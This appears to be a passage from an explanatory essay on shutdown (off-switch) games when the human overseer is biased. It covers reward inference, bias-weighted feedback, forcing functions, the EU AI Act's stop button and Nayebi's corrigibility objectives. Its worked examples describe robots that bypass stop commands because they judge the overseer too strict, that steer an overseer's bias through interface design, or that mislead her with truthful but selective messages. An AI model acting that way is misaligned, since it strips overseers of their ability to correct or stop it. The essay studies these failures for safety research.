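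The same thing can happen with stop commands. Suppose an action is worth +1, and the robot starts with the belief above (μ = 1, σ = 2), so it is 69% sure that the action is good. The strict overseer stops the action ten times in a row. If the robot assumes independent noise with s = 2.3, it ends up expecting a value of about −2.9 and is only 0.2% sure that the action is good. A robot that knew her threshold would learn from the first stop that U is below 2, become 55% sure that the action is good, and learn nothing from the other nine stops.

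Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a bad model can more easily score worse than no inference. Shah and colleagues instead measured how much reward a planner would collect, and in their grids misjudging a bias reduced the reward only slightly. The harm from a wrong model therefore depends on whether the robot's mistaken beliefs change its actions.

In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias did better than one that assumed noise, even if it had the strength of the bias wrong. Even a robot that confused a short planning horizon with a low discount factor did significantly better than one that assumed noise. This suggests that knowing an overseer is too strict may matter more to the robot than knowing exactly how strict she is.

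### What a known bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from, and were surprised that people with a known bias other than loss aversion could reveal more.

The simplest proof uses a choice between an action worth θ, a positive whole number, and an action worth 0. A rational person always takes the first action, so an observer learns nothing about the size of θ from watching her. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes chooses the action worth 0, but less often when θ is larger, so an observer can infer θ exactly from a long record of her choices.

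The driving test shows the same effect with myopia. A simulated driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane while keeping up her speed, and the robot must infer which of four weights she puts on speed. When she plans only three or five steps ahead, she drives off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and otherwise merges. When she plans seven steps ahead, she merges whatever the weight.

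| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Similarity of inferred to true weights | Return from using the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing among the four weights gives a log loss of 1.386, so the robot learned almost nothing from the driver with the longest horizon. Watching the most short-sighted driver was about as useful as ruling out two of the four weights. The last two columns come from a second method that estimates the weights directly. A similarity of 1 means the estimated weights have the right proportions, and a return of 1 means the robot drives as well as it would with the true weights. This method started its search from the true weights, which probably improved its results.

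In all these tests, the robot knew the planning horizon exactly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it, although an approximate model is enough to do better than assuming the human is noisy.

### When the model is almost right

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in a robot's model of a person can cause a large error in what the robot infers about her. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between her real behaviour and the model's predictions. The divergence is 0 when the two give every action the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities differ more.

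Their first result is that, however small the limit on the KL divergence, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation but whose reward function the robot infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This is true even if the robot sees only the actions she is most likely to take.

The proof requires actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. It uses a hypothetical person who strongly favours a tiny interval around each action in the robot's data. The intervals are so narrow that her behaviour hardly differs from the model overall, but they contain all the robot's data. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because her bias would have to coincide with the data.

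Their second result gives a limit on the error:

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

It requires strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least an amount c. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as the reward rises, it cannot become more likely again. An overseer who presses for bad offers, allows good ones, and presses again for offers that look too good to be true would break this condition.

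With plenty of data, the reasoning behind the limit is short:

1. The robot chooses the reward that best fits the behaviour under its own model.
2. The true reward fits less well under that model, but the shortfall per observation is at most the KL divergence.
3. Because the curve bends by at least c, a reward whose fit falls short by K is within a squared distance of 2K/c of the best-fitting one.

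The limit can hold even when the robot gets the sign of an action's value wrong. For example, an overseer with b = 2 and s = 2 has a 31% chance of allowing an action worth +1, while a robot that assumes b = 0 would expect 69%. The KL divergence is 0.31, and c is about 0.13 for values between −1 and +1, so the squared error can be at most about 4.8. The robot concludes that the action is worth −1, so its squared error is 4.

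Hong and colleagues also show that if a myopic person discounts at one rate and the robot assumes another, the KL divergence is at most proportional to the difference between the two rates. This limit is very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.95, it allows a divergence of 60, although 0.31 was enough to reverse the sign in the previous example.

### Tests with simulated and real people

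Hong and colleagues tested whether reward inference improves as the robot's model of the person improves. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. Some simulated people underestimated their 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others were myopic. The robot's error grew with the strength of the bias, but small errors in its model of the person never produced large errors in the inferred reward.

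The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The robot had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and others were still learning the game.

For the test with human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a simplified version of the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot modeled them as a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation program. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the imitation program's share of the mixture rose.

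This evidence is encouraging but limited. The observed behaviour came from the same imitation program, so the model was bound to become correct at the end of the range. The test shows only that nothing went badly wrong before that point. The robot also inferred only one number, and real models of people do not usually improve by moving in a straight line towards the truth.

### How the two papers fit together

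Chan and colleagues looked mostly at large errors, where the robot's model leaves out the bias entirely. The limit Hong and colleagues proved grows with the size of the error, so it allows for the poor results Chan and colleagues found. Both papers also cover small errors, and they agree that a robot that knows the type of bias but has its strength slightly wrong usually infers the reward fairly well.

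Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that squared distance is a poor measure of error, because rewards of +0.1 and −0.1 are close together but make opposite actions optimal. They also note that Hong and colleagues leave open how often strong log-concavity holds.

Using a measure based on how a reward function ranks possible plans, they proved that if a person is Boltzmann-rational, a robot with unlimited data ranks her plans correctly even if it has her noise level wrong. They also proved that if the robot has her discount factor wrong by any amount, there are reward functions for which its ranking is badly wrong.

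For example, an overseer with a discount factor of γ = 0.8 is indifferent to an action that loses 8 now and gains 10 one step later, and to one that loses 800 and gains 1,000. At the correct discount factor of 0.95, the first action is worth 1.5 and the second is worth 150, but her behaviour doesn't reveal this difference. Even if the two discount factors were only 0.001 apart, large enough payoffs could produce an error of any size.

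Skalse and Abate's result is about the worst case, and they suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid it. This seems to explain most of the disagreement, since Hong and colleagues assume that rewards have a known maximum. A robot proposing minor purchases can probably rely on such a maximum, but one making decisions with very large delayed consequences may not be able to.

### Fitting the noise level to a biased person

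A designer who cannot model a bias might hope to compensate by assuming more noise. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in 2022. They gave simulated people a known reward function to pursue, fitted a noise level to their behaviour, and used that level to infer unknown rewards. They compared this method with setting the noise level to 1 for everyone.

Fitting the noise level helped with myopia and extremal bias, but not with optimism. For people with both myopia and extremal bias, the average regret was 0.37 with the default noise level, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with the correct model of the biases. A regret of 0 means the robot does as well as if it knew the reward, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random.

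The emergency-stop result is the most relevant here. When myopic people chose the point at which to stop the robot, fitting the noise level gave only a slight, non-significant improvement.

A good fit to the noise model didn't guarantee a good inference either. An extremely short-sighted person's behaviour fit the model closely, but it fit about equally well for every reward function tested, so the robot couldn't tell which was hers. In the opening example, treating the strict overseer as noisy rather than perfect does make the robot less misled when she presses the button, since it expects −0.3 instead of −1.3. But when she doesn't press, its estimate falls from 2.0 to 1.8, further from the correct figure of 3.3.

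Ghosal and colleagues recommend overestimating a person's noise level when in doubt. Suppose a person makes a mistake that loses her 4 units of reward. A robot that assumes a Boltzmann noise level of 1 gives that choice at most a 2% chance under her true reward, so it will probably conclude that she wants something else. At a noise level of 4, the limit is 37%, so one mistake distorts the robot's inference much less. In a study with seven people, fitting the noise level improved inference from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by giving participants slippery controls. Fitting made little difference when people compared two routes, because they rarely made mistakes.

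### People who make the same mistake every time

The Boltzmann model also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who takes the same slow route to work four days in a row. The model still predicts that she will take the fastest route on the fifth day.

Their alternative applies the randomness to a person's whole policy, which is more likely the better it is:

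probability of a policy ∝ e^(expected reward/β)

After seeing some of the overseer's actions, the robot updates its beliefs about her policy. It can then predict that she will repeat a mistake, even in situations that are only similar to the earlier ones.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted people's next moves no better than chance. With less than three minutes of data on a person's behaviour, the new model did almost as well as a program trained on many recordings of human play. Robots trained with the new model also worked better with a simulated human partner than those trained with the Boltzmann model.

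Suppose the robot treats the overseer who pressed ten times as consistent, with almost no noise and a fixed threshold shift that could go either way, with a standard deviation of 2. However often she stops the action, the robot's estimate of U settles at about −0.5. That is still below the true value of +1, but much closer to it than −2.9. A robot can therefore avoid some overconfidence without knowing which bias its overseer has.

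This study tested prediction rather than reward inference, because the players' goal was known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model cannot explain what people do when their goal is known, it will not recover the right goal from their behaviour. Their model assumes that people are close to optimal, so it might not suit a very biased overseer.

### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

*AssistanceZero* (2025) tested the noise assumption in a larger task, training assistants to help a person build a structure without being told what it was. Each assistant learned with one of eight models of a human builder and then worked with all eight. Those that had learned with rational or Boltzmann-rational builders did worst, and those that had learned with builders that combined planning with imitation of people did best. The comparison doesn't show how large the difference would be with real people,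 because all the builders were models.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Skalse and Abate's earlier proof that, with unlimited data, a system that assumes Boltzmann noise learns the right behaviour only if the person chooses the best action more often than any other. The strict overseer fails this condition for every action worth between 0 and 2.

Language models trained on people's judgements have the same problem on a larger scale. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how raters' condition can bias their answers in one direction. Neural networks often tolerate much random error in their training labels, but they tend to learn errors that are always in the same direction. If a bias raises the chance that raters prefer one answer from 50% to 53%, a model that fits their choices exactly will give that answer a reward about 0.12 higher. Further training can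 exaggerate the difference.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) qualifies the reassuring result about players who were still learning Lunar Lander. It proved that if we assume only that a person eventually stops regretting her choices, we cannot in general infer anything about her preferences beyond her favourite action in each situation. Stronger guarantees are possible if she is Boltzmann-rational, but then she would already have to know the value of every action.

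Researchers have also tried modelling specific causes of error instead of general noise. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and infers a person's memory limits from their actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found that estimating the two together predicted language models' new choices better than assuming they planned optimally. A model fitted to one game also had some success in predicting choices in others. These findings about language models may not apply to people.

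### From reward inference to a single shutdown decision

These studies matter for the off switch because the press test depends on the robot's model of its overseer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's argument that a robot with a wrong prior about human rationality or values can resist correction even within a framework designed to prevent this. The opening example, with its lenient overseer, is one such case, and its conclusion follows from the formulas without any assumption about reward inference.

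Some of the advice from reward inference is wrong for an off switch. Assuming too much noise makes a robot cautious about what it has learned, but it also gives the robot a reason to ignore a press of the switch. Suppose an unbiased overseer has s = 2 and the robot has μ = 1 and σ = 2. Deferring to her is worth 1.17. If the robot assumes s = 4, it calculates that deferring is worth only 0.94, so it bypasses her and gets an expected value of 1. If it had wrongly assumed she was perfect, it would have deferred and lost nothing. The finding that a wrong noise level is harmless does not carry over either, because a robot can rank its overseer's preferences correctly and still be wrong about whether to let her stop it.

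A more informative overseer is not necessarily a better one to defer to. If a robot believes that U is about 5, with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect overseer almost never shuts it down, so the robot learns almost nothing from her. An overseer with b = 5 shuts it down half the time, which reveals whether U is above or below 5. But deferring to her is worth only 2.9, compared with 5 for the perfect overseer. Her bias could help a robot that uses her answers in later decisions, but in a single decision it only does harm.

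The theorem about tiny model errors does not apply directly either, because it requires continuous actions and an overseer can give only two answers. In the threshold model, a small mistake about b has a small effect. With s = 2 and the same belief as before, ignoring a threshold shift of 0.2 changes the calculated value of deferring by about 0.015, so the robot would make the wrong choice only if its options were already almost equally good.

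Any estimate of how often real robots would misread real overseers in this way is an extrapolation. Chan, Hong, Ghosal, Laidlaw and their colleagues studied navigation, driving, landing and cooking, but none of their robots had to choose between deferring to a person and bypassing her. Benavoli and colleagues connected inference to that choice, but their simulated overseers were noisy rather than biased. They also assumed that the overseer and the robot share a prior, which they acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

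## Ways to respond when the overseer may be biased

Designers have at least four ways to deal with an overseer who may be biased. They can make the robot correct for her bias, make it give less weight to answers that look biased, change how it asks her, or make it comply regardless of what it thinks of her judgement.

### Correcting for the bias

The press test shows a robot how to allow for a bias it knows. If it is unsure of the bias, it can average over the possibilities. Take the robot with μ = 1 and σ = 2, and an overseer with no noise whose threshold shift b is either 0 or 4. By the formula for the value of deferring, asking her is worth 1.40 if b is 0 and 0.33 if b is 4. If the robot gives b = 4 a probability of q, then

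value of deferring = 1.40 × (1 − q) + 0.33 × q.

Bypassing the overseer is worth 1, so the robot should bypass her once q, the probability that she is strict, is above about 37%. At that threshold, the robot still thinks she is more likely to be perfect than strict.

If the robot's beliefs are right, no other policy does better on average. But it has to estimate q from the overseer's past answers, and what it infers from them depends on how good it thinks its own proposals are. Suppose the proposals are worth −3 on average, but the robot thinks they are worth +1. An unbiased overseer would press for 93% of them, the same rate the robot expects from a strict overseer with b = 4. Each press therefore triples the robot's odds that she is strict. If it starts at a 10% chance, it reaches 50% after two presses in a row and begins to bypass her. It then expects to gain 1 per action but loses 3,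 when deferring would have been worth about 0.06, and it no longer gets the answers that might have corrected its beliefs.

A wrong estimate is more dangerous if a few actions could do enormous harm. Suppose there is a small chance that the action would cost 1,000, and that she would recognise this and press whether b is 0 or 4:

| Chance of a harm of 1,000 | Value of bypassing | Robot should bypass her if q is above |
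|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 46% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00 | never |

In the last row, the robot should defer even if it is certain that the overseer is strict. An overseer with b = 4 allows every action worth more than 4, so a false stop loses at most 4, but the harm she might prevent has no such limit.

A normal distribution doesn't capture this asymmetry. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the chance of a harm greater than 10 is about 1 in 50 million. A robot that assumes a normal distribution because the mathematics is convenient may therefore be far too willing to bypass its overseer. The argument depends on the overseer recognising the disaster, so it gives no reason to let someone who can't, such as the toddler in the self-driving car, control the switch.

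Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested looking for robot policies that work well with a whole class of possible overseers. In this example, that would make the robot defer only if it also doubted its own judgement. If the robot is sure that μ = 1 and prepares for the worst overseer, deferring is worth 0.33 and bypassing her is worth 1, so it bypasses her. If it also allows for the possibility that its proposals average −3, the worst case for bypassing becomes −3. Deferring can't be worth less than 0, because neither overseer lets a harmful action through, so the robot defers.

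### Giving suspect answers less weight

A robot may be able to tell that an answer is suspect without knowing how to correct it. The method that Horter and colleagues use to train language models relies on this. If their bias detector, itself a language model, estimates a probability d that a bias influenced someone's choice between two answers, that choice gets a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d))).

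Here θ is the value of d at which the weight is one half, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around it. In the Boltzmann formula, the noise level for a choice with weight w is 1/w. In the larger of their two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a choice with d = 0.2 kept almost all its weight and one with d = 0.6 kept about 0.2%.

They used two sets of questions. The BRU dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, and the CogBias dataset has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The trained models then answered new questions:

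| Model | Correct on BRU | Correct on CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 41% | 42.4% |
| Trained with the same weight for every choice | 9–10% | under 2% |
| Trained with the detector's weights | 49.2% | 67.6% |

The improvement over the original model was not statistically significant on BRU, because the test had only 21 questions, but it was significant on CogBias. With five biased choices for every correct one, the method still reached 53.5%. It barely changed the model's score on a separate truthfulness test, so the model did not seem to lose general ability.

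These results depend heavily on the detector. On CogBias, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the detector identified correctly over 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it identified correctly less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types that the detector consistently got backwards, and reversed its scores for those. Somebody therefore had to say which answers were mistakes, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

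The method works by changing the relative weight of biased and unbiased choices. Suppose three people choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct one. If all choices have equal weight, the biased answer wins, however low that weight is. Training favours the correct answer only if the correct choice has more than three times the weight of each biased one. A test on BRU supports this explanation. When the weight depended only on how likely the question was to trigger a bias, and not on which answer the person chose, accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with equal weights.

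If every answer is biased, the robot has no unbiased answers to give more weight to. In the earlier example, an overseer with b = 2 stops an action worth +1 ten times in a row. A robot that treats her as unbiased with a noise level of s = 2.3 expects a value of −2.9. If it assumes s = 10, it expects about −1.8. Assuming more noise reduces the error, but the robot still thinks the action is harmful, because under a noise-only model every press is some evidence against the action.

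A single noise level also cannot correct for the overseer's bias both when she presses the off switch and when she stays silent. For a new action with μ = 1 and σ = 2, assuming s = 3.3 gives the correct expected value of 0.0 after a press, but after silence it gives 1.7 when the correct value is 3.3.

Discounting feedback is also riskier for an off switch than for training. A detector that wrongly discards one training choice out of thousands only slightly reduces what the model learns, but when it wrongly discards a press of the off switch, the robot returns to its earlier belief about the action and goes ahead if that belief was favourable. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what is true against people's explicit feedback risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found that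 people choose less rationally. That defence is reasonable for questions with known answers, but there is usually no known correct answer to check a stop command against.

### Changing how the robot asks

Designers can also try to reduce the bias itself, starting with what happens when the overseer doesn't respond. Suppose she ignores 17% of requests and judges the rest perfectly. If an action has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 and is otherwise worth -20, letting it go ahead by default is worth 5.98 on average and stopping it by default is worth 5.81. If the chance of +10 is 0.6, stopping by default is better, at 4.98 against 4.64. A neutral default, where the robot waits until she chooses between "stop" and "go ahead", would raise the value to 7 in the first case and 6 in the second if waiting does no harm. When delay does harm, no default is fully neutral, because waiting has the same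 effect as a temporary stop.

To reduce automation bias, the robot can ask the overseer for her own judgement before it reveals its proposal. Rob could ask Alice what she would pay for a hotel before naming the one it wants to book. Measures that interrupt automatic acceptance are called cognitive forcing functions, and doctors and pilots used versions of them, such as checklists, before AI researchers did. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. All three aimed to make people think harder about the AI's explanations, and taken together they significantly reduced over-reliance compared with two simpler ways of presenting explanations. On average, they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

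The benefit may be smaller than this suggests. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing functions also reduced reliance on correct advice, which left no significant difference from people working without AI. Making an overseer think for herself also helps only if her own judgement adds something, and it doesn't if she is very strict.

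Other studies have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective measures against over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. An overseer who answers dozens of requests a day might soon switch off such a measure.

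An overseer can abandon an answer even after committing to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reconsidered their ratings with AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had highlighted something they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

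Asking for the overseer's judgment before showing her the proposal produces a useful record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting the correct decisions that became incorrect. In an experiment it describes, 20 operators scanned the same five patients and made the right biopsy recommendation 69.8% of the time before AI advice and 69.2% after it. For an off switch, the share of initial objections that the overseer drops after seeing the proposal directly estimates t, the chance that she goes along with a proposal, as long as the proposal told her nothing new.

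A gentler measure is to tell people how far to trust the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial with 72 physicians that found a gain of 7.6 points, combined two such cues. One was the language model's general accuracy, and the other was a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. These cues can help only if they are reliable, and a robot that is confidently wrong would mark even its worst proposals as high-confidence.

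For a short-sighted overseer, the interface could show an action's long-run effects. The overseer with a discount factor of γ = 0.8 stops an action that brings a loss of 3 now and a gain of 10 after ten steps, because she gives the later gain only 18% of its proper weight. A display that raised this weight to just over 50% would change her decision. None of the trials above tested such a display.

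It would also make her easier to deceive. Without it, she allows an action that causes a loss of 3 now only if the robot promises a benefit of more than about 28 after ten steps. If she gave the future its full weight, a promise of just over 5 would be enough. Her short-sightedness made her a poor judge of good proposals, but it also gave her some protection against false forecasts.

Likewise, a robot that knows which default, order of questions or display reduces a bias also knows which ones increase it. *The Veto Variable* argues that a goal of protecting people's welfare does not remove the incentive to increase bias. A robot that treats this goal as settled has no reason to harm its overseers but can still gain by making them less likely to use their veto. *AI Watchdog* reports no known tests of whether cognitive forcing protects people from manipulation in long conversations with AI.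 A sensible precaution is for someone other than the robot to design the interface and keep it the same for every proposal.

### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt, and to remain aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

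These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Most systems on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

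Automation bias is the only bias that Article 14 names. It mostly causes missed stops, so the article does not directly address an overseer who is too strict. Awareness of the bias may also be a weak remedy, since a 20-hour course on AI did not fully protect the physicians in the earlier trial from flawed advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also describes how hard it is to enforce a duty to make people aware of it.

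Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each would confirm a false match 60% of the time, and they err independently, both would confirm it only 36% of the time. Requiring two confirmations also causes more false stops. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, together they reject 19%. The law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

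### Complying whatever the overseer's errors

Every approach so far leaves the robot free to bypass an overseer if it thinks badly enough of her judgement. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, removes that freedom. His robot has five objectives in order of priority:

1. wait for the overseer's answer;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid side effects that are hard to reverse;
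5. do the task well.

The robot adds up its scores on these objectives, with weights large enough that a lower objective can never outweigh a higher one. Let a₁ to a₅ be the weights. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective, and both bypassing and switching itself off score −1, so waiting gains 2a₁. It costs nothing on the second. On the others, it could cost at most 2a₃ for truthfulness, a₄ for side effects and 2Ba₅ for the task, where task values lie between −B and B. The robot therefore always waits if

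a₁ > a₃ + a₄/2 + Ba₅.

This condition does not depend on the overseer's reliability. Nayebi's Theorem 1 shows that in a one-round game, under this and two similar conditions on the weights, the robot always waits, keeps the switch working and sends only truthful messages. This holds whether the overseer is noisy, strict or lenient, and whatever she and the robot each know. The robot never applies the press test, so it does not need to estimate her bias when deciding whether to wait.

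The table compares this robot with one that knows the overseer's threshold and makes the best move. The overseer has no noise, and σ is 2.

| Average value of proposals | Overseer | Always waiting | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | Strict (b = 4) | 0.33 | 1.00 (bypass) |
| μ = 1 | Unbiased | 1.40 | 1.40 (defer) |
| μ = 1 | Lenient (b = −4) | 1.03 | 1.03 (defer) |
| μ = −1 | Strict (b = 4) | 0.03 | 0.03 (defer) |
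| μ = −1 | Unbiased | 0.40 | 0.40 (defer) |
| μ = −1 | Lenient (b = −4) | −0.67 | 0.00 (switch off) |

A robot that always defers to an overseer who stops too many good actions loses 0.67 per proposal. The robot that wrongly decided its overseer was strict lost about 3.06 per action compared with deferring. Always deferring is therefore a good policy if such mistakes are reasonably likely. But if the overseer is as strict as she seems and the robot's proposals are as good as it thinks, the robot keeps losing value by deferring for as long as she oversees it.

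The last row shows a different problem. An obedient robot can still do harm if its overseer doesn't stop it. Nayebi proves that obedience and benefit are independent. In his example, the action is worth −2 to the overseer, switching the robot off is worth −1, and she approves everything. The robot waits and tells the truth, as it should, but she ends up with −2.

Guaranteeing that the robot does no harm on average requires two more assumptions. Vigilance means that the overseer always presses the shutdown button when, given what she knows, the action is worse than switching the robot off. Caution means that switching the robot off at the start is not harmful on average. A strict overseer with no noise is vigilant because she never misses a stop, but lenient, over-trusting and noisy overseers are not. The guarantee of no harm on average therefore covers only overseers whose errors are all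 false stops, although the guarantee of obedience covers every kind.

A real robot would have to learn these objectives, so Nayebi also gives a limit on the chance that it fails to wait, lies or causes avoidable side effects:

chance of failure ≤ ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

The three Δs are safety margins that depend on the gaps between the weights. The error ε is the robot's shortfall in planning plus four times the largest error in its learned objectives. With margins of 10 and an ε of 0.1, the chance of failure is at most 3%. But ε depends on the largest error across all possible situations, and a system with a small average error in training can still have a large error in a new situation, which might include an attempt to shut it down.

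The results for many rounds are weaker. The proof requires a cap on later rewards unless the discount factor is below one third, or lower still for some ways of measuring side effects. The short-sighted overseer in the earlier example had a discount factor of 0.8. The condition for net benefit is even stricter. As the theorem defines its terms, the expected task value in the worst safe round must be at least as large as the highest value possible in any round, which could be true only if every round achieved that highest value.

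Other proposals also try to make compliance independent of the overseer's judgement. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues argue for utilities that give shutdown commands strict priority over every other task, so that no amount of task value could outweigh a command. This would not require a known maximum B. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts updates to that goal. It points out that the off-switch game assumes a robot that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build reliably.

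Nayebi's robot can still use what it knows about its overseer's bias when deciding what to tell her. If she is too strict, it can explain why it thinks the action is worthwhile and leave the decision to her. But it chooses among truthful messages by predicting how she will respond, and a truthful message can leave things out. With a short-sighted overseer, it could describe an action's immediate benefit but omit the later harm. Whether the fourth objective would prevent this depends on which side effects the designers tell the robot to count.
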